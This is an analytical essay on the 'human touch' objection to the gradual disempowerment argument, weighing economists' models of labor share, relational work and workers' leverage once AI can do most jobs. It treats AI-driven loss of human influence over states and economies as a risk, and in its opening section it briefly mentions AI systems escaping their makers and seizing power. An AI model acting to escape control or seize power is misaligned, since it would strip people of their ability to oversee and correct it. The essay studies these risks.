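# The "human touch" objection to the gradual disempowerment argument

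## The argument and the objection to it

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors set out the idea in 2025. They argue that people can end up with little say over how the world runs even if every AI does just what its owner asks, whereas the more familiar worry is that an AI system with bad goals will escape its makers and seize power.

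The "human touch" objection rests on people's preference for getting some things from other people. For example, bars hire pianists even though recorded music costs almost nothing. If that preference lasts, paid human work will too, and people may also keep some influence over firms and governments. Economists developed this idea in response to fears about unemployment, and it is less clear that it also answers the fear of losing influence.

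### How people would lose their influence

*Position*, the conference version of the paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes two ways people keep large institutions serving their interests. The explicit way is through voting and choosing what to buy. The other, implicit alignment, arises because institutions need human labor and thought to function, so a state or firm that ruins its people's lives damages itself. This safeguard is easy to overlook because no society has yet had to do without it.

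The economic step of the argument begins when AI can do a job better or more cheaply than a person. Firms that switch to AI undercut firms that don't, so an employer who would rather keep human staff must switch too or lose business. Income that once went to wages now goes to whoever owns the machines. Firms then have less reason to please workers and, as wages disappear, less reason to please ordinary customers. They also have more money to influence policy and public opinion, and a reason to use it to speed up the replacement of workers. At this point the economic change begins to affect politics and culture.

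David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the co-authors, made the political half of the argument in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In his view, Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. He cites Prussia, which began schooling its subjects in the 1700s because armies of musketeers, who needed some education, beat knights and badly armed peasants. The elites disliked the change but made it anyway. Duvenaud fears that the same pressure could lead states to treat people worse once they no longer need them.

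Being needed gives people leverage, because they can win concessions from anyone who would lose something necessary if they withdrew. Kulveit and colleagues rely on four sources of this leverage. Workers spend their wages, so firms make what workers want. Workers can strike. They pay taxes on what they earn, which gives the state a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to do so. Finally, some workers are the soldiers and police every government needs to enforce its orders. Duvenaud imagines someone announcing on the radio that he is the new president. Today people can call a soldier they know to find out whether the army supports him. If the army consists of robots, people can't check this way, and the would-be president doesn't have to win over any troops.

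Gradual disempowerment could be relative, meaning that people are well off, possibly richer than ever, but lose influence over an economy that has outgrown them. It could also be absolute, meaning that they can no longer meet their basic needs. Duvenaud expects the relative kind to come first and to feel pleasant, with cheap services and good apartments. He sees the danger coming after the economy has doubled many times, when a basic resource such as land or power runs short and people have to compete with machines for it. He admits that this is one of the vaguer parts of the argument, and that people might keep collecting a small share of the wealth forever. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects disempowerment by default even if developers succeed in aligning AI with its users, and thinks people are unlikely to survive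 it for long.

So an argument that people will stay comfortable, and no more than that, answers the absolute version and leaves the relative one standing.

### The objection in five steps

As a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, the objection needs three premises and two inferences:

1. People value some work because a human does it.
2. AI cannot supply that value, however good its output.
3. Demand for such work will be large and will last.
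4. So people will keep a paid role in the economy.
5. So people will keep leverage over firms and states.

The phrase "human touch" comes from Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank in Washington. His EIG essay, *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, uses as evidence jobs that machines could have taken long ago but did not. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895, yet hotels and restaurants still hire pianists for background music. The United States now has over 200,000 working musicians and composers, more than at any time since 1850. The Chili's restaurant chain began using tablets to take orders and payment in 2013, but the country still has 1.9 million waiters.

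The example of musicians is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader commented under the essay that the US population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only about two and a half times. The occupation survived a century of recorded music, but with roughly half as many musicians per person. Ozimek concedes that lower cost or higher quality can outweigh the human touch, as happened with the musicians who accompanied silent films.

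Daniel Susskind, another economist, writes that automation has "preference limits" because people may care about the process of a task as well as its outcome. He gives three reasons why they might. The first is aesthetic, since part of the wonder of the Sistine Chapel ceiling is that a man painted it. The second is achievement. Chess between humans is more popular than it has been in decades, even though chess programs have been far stronger than any human for years. The third is empathy. A machine can learn to recognize what a person feels, often better than people do, but it cannot share the feeling unless it is conscious, and a dying patient may want somebody who shares it. Susskind also thinks that professionals overrate how much of their work is like this, because many clients who seemed to value a friendly accountant mainly wanted their tax return filed.

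The economist Alex Imas makes the most ambitious version of the objection. The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (2026) discussed his argument just after Google DeepMind had appointed him "Director of AGI Economics". In *What will be scarce?*, Imas defines the relational sector as all work in which the human is part of what the customer pays for. The sector includes artists and craftspeople, but also nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, clergy and hotel staff. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people have more money left over, and he expects them to spend a growing share of it in the relational sector.

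Imas makes a stronger claim than Ozimek. Ozimek grants that evidence is hard to come by but suggests that the human touch is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as their incomes rise. A normal good can still take a shrinking share of a growing budget. Imas maintains that human work is a luxury in the economist's sense, meaning that its share of spending grows as incomes rise. Philip Trammell makes a related argument about human-intrinsic goods, such as a concert by human performers. Imas adds that his account fits rich countries best, and that the prospects are more worrying for poorer countries that depend on making commodities for the rich.

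### How it differs from comparative advantage

Economists have an older reason to expect that people will keep working, one that doesn't depend on a preference for human company. Even if machines did everything better than people, machine time would be limited, and an hour spent on one task couldn't be spent on another. It would therefore make sense to use machines where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. Susskind gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi, who should not give up football to knit even if he is the fastest knitter in the world.

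The argument shows that some work is left for people, but not that it pays enough to live on, as Susskind stresses. In a theoretical chapter on an economy where computers can do all valuable work, Restrepo (2025) finds that wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what the worker does. If that computing power is cheap, wages are low.

Duvenaud replies that employing people is a burden even at low wages. He says firms would not hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour even if the law allowed it, because supervising them would cost more than they produce. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, goes further and argues that once factories and offices run at machine speed, a human in the process slows everything down and introduces errors that somebody has to fix.

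None of this directly answers the human-touch argument. A concertgoer who wants a human violinist values the violinist's presence rather than seeing it as an inconvenience in producing the sound. The price of computing power doesn't cap the violinist's fee either, because no amount of computing power can supply a human performer. The fee depends on what audiences will pay and on how many other violinists are looking for work. But the human-touch argument applies only to tasks where customers care who does them, far fewer than comparative advantage, which applies to every task in the economy.

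### Jobs, wages, labor share and leverage

People can keep "an economic role" in several senses, which an invented example helps to separate. Before AI, a country has 100 workers and nothing runs without them. After AI, machines make all the ordinary goods by themselves, and the same 100 people teach, perform and wait on tables.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with jobs | 100 | 100 |
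| Average wage | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Total income | $10 million | $100 million |
| Labor share (wages as a part of total income) | 60% | 12% |
| Income lost if everybody stops work | $10 million (all of it) | $12 million (12%) |

In a hypothetical economy, labor's share of income has dropped from 60% to 12%, though everyone still has a job and wages have doubled. An economist worried about unemployment would be reassured, but a general strike, which used to stop the country, now costs it about an eighth of its income.

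The four can diverge in other ways too. If 50 people earned $240,000 each and the other 50 earned nothing, the labor share would still be 12%, with half the jobs gone. Pay is also a poor guide to leverage, which depends on what would stop if people stopped working. Suppose that five of the 100 workers, on the average wage, were the only people able to keep the power grid running. Their pay would be 0.6% of total income, but they could force the government to negotiate within an afternoon.

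The economists acknowledge some of these gaps. Imas thinks the labor share may well shrink, though not to zero, while the relational sector remains a substantial part of the economy. In Restrepo's model, the labor share does go to zero, even though people continue to earn wages. Restrepo also distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. Playing the piano in a hotel bar seems to be supplementary. In his model, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

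### Where each step can fail

The first premise is true of some work and false of a great deal more. Few people mind who assembled their phone.

The second depends on buyers knowing what they are getting. Ozimek mentions a supposed Picasso that sold for $2 million and turned out in 2008 to be a forgery. The owner was unhappy although the picture looked exactly like a Picasso, which supports the idea that people pay for the maker as well as the object. But the sale also suggests that a good enough fake earns the full price until somebody finds out. AI companions pose a harder problem, because many users grow attached to them despite knowing what they are.

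Whether demand for human work will be large and lasting depends partly on tastes, and Susskind doubts that these are absolute. He finds it implausible that patients would insist on a human doctor's diagnosis no matter how much better the machine became. Demand also depends on who has money to spend. Ozimek expects a surge in demand for fine dining, personal trainers and handmade goods if "the politics are sorted" and the gains from AI reach most people through redistribution, which he calls a political challenge rather than an economic one. That is reasonable for his purposes, but as a reply to Kulveit and colleagues it is nearly circular, since they doubt that ordinary people will keep the political influence to secure redistribution. Without redistribution, the customers for human work would mostly be the owners of machines. Kulveit objects to such forecasts more broadly in *Post-AGI economics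 as if nothing ever happens*. He argues that economists change a few parameters and leave the structure of society as it was, which makes most of their models of the post-AGI period "irrelevant or actively misleading".

Even if demand for the human touch is strong, the income from it might go mostly to a few stars, or be spread thinly over millions of low-paid people. Ozimek accepts that pay could be low and proposes a wage subsidy, which again depends on a government willing to provide it.

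The economists offer little support for the remaining step in the objection, the inference that an economic role gives people leverage, because they were writing about something else. Ozimek and Susskind discuss work and income, and Imas discusses spending and employment. Imas even remarks that a tailor or a teacher in the relational sector may still be selling that labor to capital. The paper's critics have mostly made other arguments too. Readers who disputed it online when it appeared argued that shareholders would still own the AI systems and could ask them for advice, and Wiblin challenged Duvenaud with similar arguments. Wiblin came closest to the human touch objection when he relayed researcher Tom Davidson's point that if people remain the big spenders, their preferences will keep shaping culture. Duvenaud agreed that there would be a niche for culture that people like, but he expected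 it to be tiny compared with the machine economy and imagined AIs producing that culture.

Duvenaud says, however, that he would not be very scared of a government run by machines if people were still "indispensable in some important roles". The objection works against him only if human-touch jobs are roles of that sort, and the answer differs across the four channels. Wages from such jobs would keep people in the market as consumers, and taxes on those wages would give the state some stake in their welfare, both in proportion to the sector's size. Strikes look weaker, because a walkout by nurses would do serious harm but one by waiters and musicians would mostly be an inconvenience.

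A taste for live music does nothing to keep humans in the army or the police. Susskind's separate category of "moral limits" might, because it covers the conviction that a human should pull the trigger or pass the sentence, whatever customers prefer. These jobs carry power directly, and Duvenaud expects them to face the strongest competitive pressure to replace humans. He expects politicians to promise to keep humans in the loop, then drop the promise because humans slow things down.

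## Economic models of a taste for human work

*Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a March 2026 essay by the economist Trammell, makes the best mathematical case for the objection. In every standard model of full automation, labor's share of income falls toward zero. Trammell shows that a mild taste for human work could push it toward 100% instead, then explains why he thinks it probably won't.

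### How a mild taste can dominate spending

In Trammell's example, people consume machine output (K) and human work (L). Their utility, a measure of how well off this makes them, is

u = 10(1 - exp(-K)) + (1 - exp(-L))

Machine output can provide up to 10 units of utility, and human work can provide at most 1. Nobody needs human work to live well, and the first bit of it is worth only a tenth as much as the first bit of machine output.

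What people spend depends on prices, and prices follow marginal utility, the benefit of one more unit. Suppose an extra hour of human work would please buyers five times as much as an extra unit of machine output but cost only twice as much. Buyers would shift money toward human work and bid up its price until the gap closed. In the formula, the marginal utility of machine output is 10exp(-K) and that of human work is exp(-L). Multiplying each by its quantity gives the amount people spend on it, so

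labor share = L exp(-L) / (L exp(-L) + 10K exp(-K))

The number of workers per person can't grow, so L stays at 1 while machines multiply.

| Machine output (K) | Value of one more unit of machine output | Value of one more unit of human work | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.37 | 99% |

In this example, machine output becomes so plentiful that its price collapses, while human work never becomes more valuable. Once K is large enough, each doubling of K cuts the value of a further unit by more than half, so people get twice as much machine output and spend less on it. Trammell points out that the same happens with any fixed ceiling on what machines can offer, however high.

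Workers would have less leverage than a labor share of 99% suggests. At K = 10, human work provides only 0.63 of the 10.63 units of utility, or about 6%, so a general strike would leave everyone about 94% as well off as before. Workers still earn nearly all the income because prices reflect the value of one more unit, not the value of all the work together.

### Why standard models miss it

Most growth models combine everything an economy makes into a single "output", which people can consume or turn into new machines at a constant rate. In such a model, the labor share stays high only if people remain necessary for making machines as well as consumer goods. That is hard to believe once robots can do any job, since few people care whether a human helped to build a mining robot. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), for example, machines eventually take over every task and capital's share of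 income goes to 100%. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines what happens to labor income as the range of tasks that need a human shrinks to nothing. If a taste for human performers lasted, some tasks would always need a human.

Trammell suggests modeling machines and consumption separately:

- consumption = u((1 - s)K, L)
- growth in machines = sAK - δK

Here, s is the fraction of machines that build more machines, A is the number of new machines each of these builds per period, and δ is the fraction of machines that wear out per period. Human work doesn't appear in the second line, so the number of machines can grow very quickly while singers stay as scarce as before.

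Standard models also tend to assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same way, which rules out luxuries. In Trammell's example, human work is a luxury. When there are 5 units of machine output and 1 unit of human work per person, somebody with less than 38% of the average budget buys only machine output. The average person spends about half their budget on human work, and a very rich person spends close to five-sixths. If everyone became richer and prices stayed the same, a larger share of spending would go to human work.

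These results concern the labor share, which can fall while wages rise. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell gives a simple case in which total output is (√K + √L)², where K is capital and L is labor. With L at 1, raising K from 1 to 100 raises the wage from 2 to 11 but lowers the labor share from 50% to 9%. Wages fall under other assumptions, for instance if an increase in robots leaves each worker with fewer natural resources to work with.

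### Other things that stay scarce

The example has only two goods, and human work is the only one in limited supply. Trammell's simplest reply is that many other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts, flight paths for private jets, and products that patents keep scarce. Any of these could absorb the money that people no longer need for ordinary goods. Mining makes up 1.2% of US GDP today, while arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1%, with wages in that sector coming to less than 0.6%. These figures give no particular reason to expect spending to shift toward human performers rather than mined resources.

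Some goods keep their value because people use them to compete. An army's strength depends on the size of its opponent's, so building more weapons doesn't satisfy the demand for weapons. Trammell calls these contest goods and includes cybersecurity, marketing and legal services. If only a person's share of the total matters, doubling the total halves the price and leaves spending unchanged. Spending can also fall, as it might in a lawsuit where both sides already have more lawyers than they can use. But if the side with the bigger military budget almost always wins, an extra weapon never loses its value, and military spending could take a growing share of the economy. This possibility fits Kulveit and colleagues' fear that competition between states will displace people, whatever customers prefer.

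Status can also come from owning things. Rich people may hire human musicians to impress each other, but they also buy sports teams and found rocket companies, and some simply want to be the richest. Trammell argues that people who compete through investment will save more than those who spend on human services, and will end up owning most of the wealth. A philanthropist who wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible would have the same effect, because they would always have a use for more machines. In principle, two such people could drive the labor share to zero, even if everyone else strongly preferred human musicians.

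Imas disputed this when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed both economists in 2026. He said that tycoons have usually ended up buying things or building libraries, and that if most people had enough machines, the return on owning more would fall and the rich would consume more. Trammell replied that great fortunes have shrunk because their owners died and left them to heirs or foundations that spent them, which might stop happening if people could live forever. Imas conceded that someone who wanted wealth purely for its own sake would behave as Trammell described. A few such people would be enough for the argument to hold, provided governments let them keep what they accumulate.

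### Human work takes up the buyer's time

People can enjoy most of what workers make today without giving up much time. Nobody has to spend an afternoon with the person who built their washing machine. If human work is valuable only for the human touch, buyers have to spend time with it, and Trammell argues that better machine-made experiences will make that time more expensive. He changes the formula to

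u = (1 - L)N(1 - exp(-K)) + L

where L is now the fraction of a person's time that goes to human-intrinsic goods, and N is the quality of what machines offer. A life spent entirely on human performances is worth 1, and one spent entirely on machine-made experiences is worth N(1 - exp(-K)). If that expression is greater than 1, every hour with a human performer leaves the person worse off, so they buy none. With N = 2, this happens once K passes about 0.69. Making the human performance free wouldn't help, because the formula doesn't include its price.

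Trammell gives the example of Waymo, the driverless taxi service. He thinks rich people who prefer Waymo wouldn't take an Uber with a human driver even if it were free, just as most people wouldn't go back to slow, bumpy horses. Other human-made goods also take the place of better ones, since a human-cooked meal uses up appetite and handmade furniture takes up room in the house. A machine-made sweater with one human stitch would avoid this problem, but he doubts anyone means that by the human touch. The argument implies that wages could fall along with the labor share. Horses became much rarer once they were no longer the best transport, and he suggests that pay could similarly collapse for everyone except a few outstanding musicians.

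Waymo is an easy case for him, since few passengers pay for the driver's company. The formula also makes the choice all or nothing, because it treats a person's thousandth hour with other people as being as valuable as the first. If the first few hours mattered much more, people would keep buying those and spend the rest of their time with machines. The argument also suits entertainment better than care. Childcare saves parents time, and a hospital patient is in bed all afternoon whether the nurse is a person or a robot. In such cases the human only has to be better than the robot at that job, not better than everything else the buyer could be doing.

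### New goods raise the ceiling

The first formula also assumes that machines can never offer more than 10 units of utility. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 making the same assumption. They might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly all their extra income on singers. A thousand years later, almost none of the economy goes to singers, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. To allow for this, he uses

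u = N(1 - exp(-K/N)) + (1 - exp(-L))

where N is the most utility that machine-made goods can provide, and rises as people or machines invent new ones. The result depends on how fast it rises. Suppose, as an illustration, that N is always half of K, and L is still 1. The value of one more unit of machine output then stays at exp(-2), or about 0.135, however many units there are. Spending on machines keeps growing and the labor share falls from about 21% at K = 10 to 3% at K = 100. If inventors had stopped when K was 10, leaving N at 5, the labor share at K = 100 would have been almost 100%.

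If invention were slower, so that N grew only with the square root of K, the labor share of spending on consumption would instead rise from 47% at K = 10 to 99% at K = 100. Trammell expects that if new ideas became this hard to find, more and more machines would work on research, and the money people stopped spending on finished machine goods would pay for that research rather than for singers. Research and development has already grown from less than 1% of US GDP before 1950 to 3.5% today.

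Coca-Cola shows how a product can lose market share without anybody copying it. The company can restrict the supply of Coke to keep the price up, which workers as a whole have never been able to do with their labor. Yet the original drink fell from over 50% of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today. If the only rival had been 7Up, people would have tired of 7Up and paid more for Coke, but other companies kept inventing new sodas. Trammell thinks "made by a human" will protect workers about as well as being the original protected Coke.

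New goods haven't always been bad for labor. In Velic's (2019) model, people keep moving to more sophisticated products, and automating these takes better machines, which remain scarce, so workers keep a large share of income despite centuries of automation. Likewise, singers remained a tiny part of the economy in the Mongolian example, but workers as a whole did not, because people were also needed to make the cars and smartphones. Trammell's forecast depends on machines being able to invent the next products and make them without human help.

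### Imas's case for a large human sector

Imas's forecast that cheap goods will free up money for the relational sector builds on work by the economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute most past shifts between sectors to rising incomes. If human services are also harder to automate, they become relatively expensive, which raises their share of spending further.

Imas thinks much of the extra money won't go to better machines, because many desires are comparative. He draws on the French thinker René Girard, who held that people want things partly because others want them. It is harder to have enough status than enough food when the neighbors are also getting richer. Human work seems well suited to this kind of desire because a tailor's hours are limited, while a machine can always make another copy.

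But a sports team or a house on the beach satisfies the same desire, so comparison alone doesn't favor human work. Imas's argument therefore also depends on the claim that human involvement makes a product feel exclusive in a way that AI involvement doesn't, which he bases on his own experiments. He accepts that land, energy and computing power may absorb a lot of income, and that people have limited time. A reader replied under Imas's essay that limited time would matter most if a few people owned the machines, because a small group of owners can use only so many services and everybody else would be competing to provide them.

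Imas's conclusion that the labor share won't fall to zero rests on the relational sector being large. But a sector's size doesn't determine how much of its income goes to workers. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) describes an economy's labor share as the average of its sectors' labor shares, weighted by sector size. Suppose relational work makes up 30% of an economy and pays 80% of its income to workers, while the rest pays 50%. The overall labor share is 59%. Now suppose the relational sector doubles to 60%, but machines take over its paperwork and reduce its labor share to 40%, and the rest of the economy no longer needs workers. The overall share falls to 24%.

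Imas expects machines to take over that kind of work. He told Patel that he would still count a doctor's job as relational if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient, as long as patients would pay more for that part. This supports his forecast about jobs better than his forecast about labor's share of income. A share that is "not zero" could also be very small. Trammell notes that a stable labor share below 5% would concentrate influence almost as much as a share of zero.

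### Services that need a human

A reader commented under Trammell's essay that the Waymo comparison doesn't fit many services. A tantra workshop run by a robot, for example, would not be a tantra workshop at all. In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) use the term "constitutive human presence" for cases where the buyer is paying for a particular person's attention, judgment or responsibility. Their examples include therapy, handmade ceramics, and the work of doctors and lawyers, who are legally answerable for their advice. If they are right, no improvement in AI could produce a substitute, because a machine would be supplying something different.

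Trammell can accept all of this, since it is how he defines a human-intrinsic good. But people bought other sodas even though none of them was Coca-Cola. The objection holds only if there is a human service that people would refuse to give up for anything else they could do with the money or the time. He admits that such services may exist. He writes that even after spending a quintillion dollars, inventors might not come up with entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

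Therapy and care for the dying may be better examples than sport of work people want humans to do, because people in distress want more than entertainment. McGurk and Khachaturov think the case for human workers is strong in professional care and weaker in companionship, where lonely users may accept an AI. They also warn that buyers might pay a high premium for human work but still support few livelihoods. Legal rules requiring a human lawyer or judge could protect some jobs, though Trammell told Patel he expects such rules to be transitional.

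The same reader added that almost everyone would rather live in a future with other people than be the only human in it. That is surely right, but it is weak evidence of demand for paid human work, because friends and family provide most human company for free, and unpaid company adds nothing to the labor share.

### The assumption that decides it

Whether the labor share rises or falls in these models depends mainly on how fast the value of another unit of machine output falls as output grows. Income shifts toward human work if each doubling of machine output cuts that value by more than half, and toward the owners of machines if it cuts it by less than half.

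Evidence from computing is mixed. Patel cites a finding by the economist Chad Jones that computing's share of the economy has shrunk even as the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. Trammell told him that one could describe Moore's law pessimistically as the value of computation halving every 18 months. This is how machine output behaves in the first formula. But Patel says that an H100, an Nvidia chip for running AI, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although far more computing power is available. Better AI models have created new uses for the chips, much as a rising N does. Three years of rental prices for one chip are weak evidence about the whole economy, but they are what one would expect early on if Trammell is right.

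Imas accepts the logic, and told Patel that the labor share goes to zero if new machine-made goods appear fast enough and human services don't expand in the same way. Replying to Trammell under his own essay, Imas said their real disagreement is over how much work counts as relational. He considers performers a misleading example because he has in mind education, care and hospitality, which are already large. Trammell granted that if these services are partly relational, spending on the human touch may have risen a lot over time, unlike spending on singers.

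A broader category helps workers, but in the new-goods model it only delays the decline. Suppose human work could provide ten times as much utility, with N still at half of K. The labor share would then be 21% at K = 100 instead of at K = 10, and it would still fall to 3% by K = 1,000. The delay lasts as long as machine output takes to grow tenfold, which is 78 years at 3% annual growth and about nine years at 30%.

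The labor share would stop falling only if people kept finding new human services whose value grew as fast as that of new machine products. Imas expects many of the new goods to be relational. Trammell thinks people will probably fail to keep up, because human bodies and minds can provide only a limited range of new services, while superintelligent machines could make a practically unlimited range of products. He calls this his central prediction, but told Patel that "it could go either way".

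## Spending, employment and bargaining power

The strength of the evidence for the objection depends on which workers one counts. Performers are a tiny part of the economy. Imas's relational sector is a large part, but many of its workers would have their jobs today even if customers didn't care who did the work.

### The size of the human sector

Recent official figures are close to Trammell's 1.1% of US GDP for arts, entertainment and recreation. The St. Louis Fed's *Value Added by Industry* series, updated in September 2026, shows the sector producing $331 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. Earlier estimates for the third quarter of 2025 were a little higher. In January 2026 the data site YCharts' *US GDP* page gave the sector's share as 1.2%, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series gave its size as $360 billion. The Bureau has since lowered its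 estimate to $324 billion, or slightly over 1% of GDP.

Pay in the sector, including benefits, came to $170 billion in 2024, or just under 0.6% of GDP, according to the Bureau's *Compensation of employees* series. Only $89 billion of that went to people in performing arts, spectator sports and museums. The rest went to staff at places such as gyms, casinos and amusement parks. These figures leave out the self-employed, including many musicians, but the sector's total output includes their earnings and is still only about 1% of GDP.

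The sector had 2.65 million employees in 2024, according to the Bureau's *Full-time and part-time employees* series. Imas counts nearly 50 million people in his broader group, or roughly three in ten US workers. Hotels and restaurants explain some of the gap, since adding them raises the share of GDP to 4.3%, according to YCharts. No official series counts relational workers specifically. Imas adds up whole industries, so his total includes hospital billing staff and school cleaners.

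A bigger problem is that most of these industries have never had machines that could do the work. Trammell names haircuts, nursing and teaching as services that have always needed a lot of labor, because nothing else could match human hands and minds. We can't infer from a hospital employing a nurse to insert a drip and turn a patient over whether the patient would refuse a capable robot. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), a podcast interview, Ozimek imagines machines lifting nursing-home residents out of their chairs while the staff spend more time talking to them. The home might also employ fewer staff. Ozimek admits that the human touch is hard to quantify, and nobody knows how many of the 50 million would keep their jobs if it were all they had to offer.

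### Jobs that machines could already do

Musicians are better evidence than nurses because recordings can replace them. But only about 200,000 musicians still work in the US, or about one in 800 workers. Their number per person has halved since 1900, so their share of the country's wages has also fallen unless their pay has roughly doubled relative to everyone else's.

Ozimek's other examples are harder to interpret. His EIG essay mentions that the United States still has 3.2 million cashiers, but that may be because self-checkout tills leave the scanning to the customer. He also points to the Olive Garden restaurant chain, where diners can order and pay on a tablet but a waiter still greets them and offers to take the order. This suggests that the waiter provides something extra, although somebody would have to bring the food anyway.

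Imas begins his essay with Starbucks. The company automated more of its coffee-making and tried to run its stores with fewer workers, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that customers were staying longer because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats. Starbucks had a reason to save on wages, so its reversal is some evidence that customers value human service. However, chairs and ceramic cups don't depend on a human barista, and extra staff also shorten the queue. The company also changed several things at once, and it compared well-staffed cafes with thinly staffed ones rather than with cafes where robots do everything well, which nobody has yet offered its customers.

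### What people buy as they get richer

About 40% of American workers were farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% are today. As food became cheap, people spent their extra money on other things, and workers moved into the industries that produced them. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimate that rising incomes explain over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. Imas concludes that richer people want different things, as well as more of the same. But the estimate covers shifts between agriculture, manufacturing and services, and services include banking and software, so a household that spends more on services may be spending less on human company.

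Imas also cites the government's 2022 survey of consumer spending, in which the highest-income fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the lowest-income fifth. The gap was much wider for dining out, entertainment and education. These categories are only rough guides too, since entertainment includes televisions and much education spending is for a qualification.

The economist Joachim Hubmer, whose work both Imas and Trammell cite, divided consumer spending into 362 goods and found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take more labor to produce. Machines and other capital goods also became cheaper relative to consumer goods. In Trammell's models, both patterns could have kept the labor share up, but it fell. Hubmer's explanation is that technological change kept creating new uses for capital, and that this outweighed the change in what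 people bought.

The fall in the labor share was modest. The full-length version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the US share as having stayed around 60% for over a century. A lower share also doesn't have to mean lower wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialized economies it examines, the labor share is above the level that would maximize wages, so a technology that reduced it could raise wages. This result assumes competitive markets and may not hold if the share falls because a few firms have gained the power to overcharge.

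Hubmer's finding also supports the "human touch" objection less than it first appears to, because he counts labor anywhere in the supply chain, including people the customer never meets. A rich household's lawyer might employ a dozen clerks, and the household would probably be glad if a machine did the clerks' work for less.

Imas argues that what billionaires buy now suggests human work has a future. They buy handmade clothes, original art and carefully prepared food, and devote a surprising amount of time to getting other people to discuss their opinions online. He expects more people to live like this if everybody becomes richer.

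Trammell replied in a comment under Imas's essay that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero, even though we are now hundreds of times richer. Today's billionaires can only choose from today's goods, and Trammell compares using them to predict future spending with using someone who had 40 times the average income in medieval England to predict how an American on $40,000 spends money in 2026. The medieval lord might well have kept a minstrel, but the American can get entertainment from a phone, so the new-goods argument applies here too.

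Imas, by contrast, thinks factories destroyed the work of weavers and cabinetmakers because most households were poor and a cheap machine-made chair was good enough. He expects spending to return to things that people make once everyone can easily afford the machine-made versions, so the decline of artisans would be temporary.

That could happen, but there is little sign of it yet. Even in a country as rich as the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up about the same share of GDP as their long-term average of 1.03%, according to YCharts. Imas can fairly reply that education and health care have grown enormously. But machines couldn't do most of that work, so we can't tell from its growth whether people wanted humans or had no alternative. The evidence supports Trammell's view where a good substitute has existed for a long time, as in music.

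### What a strike would stop

*When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti's direct reply to Imas, argues that even if Imas is right about jobs, people would still lose their power. If every podcaster, personal chef and craft brewer went on strike, nothing would happen, whereas a strike by truck drivers can stop a whole economy.

Three occupations show how differently this would work out:

| | Performer | Nurse | Power engineer |
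|---|---|---|---|
| Do customers want a human? | Usually | For comfort, more than for technical tasks | No |
| What a strike stops today | Shows | Medical treatment | Repairs, and eventually electricity |
| What it stops once machines can do the technical work | Shows | Human company for patients | Nothing |

Power engineers have the most leverage today, but demand for human workers protects their jobs the least, because nobody cares whether a human keeps the electricity running. Performers have the most protection but the least leverage. An orchestra could still win a raise from a concert hall that has sold tickets to hear human players, but it would have little to threaten the government with.

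Nurses are the hardest case for the disempowerment argument. Their strikes frighten governments because patients could die without medical care. If machines could provide that care during a strike, patients would miss the nurses but still get their treatment. Teachers may lose leverage less obviously, because they are less valuable to a state that no longer needs their pupils as workers or soldiers.

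Taxes depend on what people earn, whatever their job. A 25% tax on all US pay in arts, entertainment and recreation would raise about $43 billion, or 0.15% of GDP. The same tax on Imas's broader sector would raise far more, as long as wages there held up. Even well-paid performers might lose the influence they get from investing their savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* examines the point at which automation can fund its own expansion without workers' savings.

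Borretti considers the objection to his own argument that rich countries have moved most of their workers into services without becoming dictatorships. He answers that about 80% of the French economy is services, but strikes in the remaining 20% can still paralyze the country, so office workers benefit from the leverage of dockers and truck drivers. He doesn't much like this answer because it is hard to test. If he is right, democracy could look healthy until machines took over the last essential jobs.

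### Oil states and marginal cultures

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and oil producers are the usual example. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, while the government can use its oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. They expect a state funded by AI profits to behave similarly.

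*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. Most Saudi citizens are far from destitute, but they can't vote the king out. Having a large service sector, with plenty of teachers, nurses and waiters, has not given them control of a state that depends on oil revenue.

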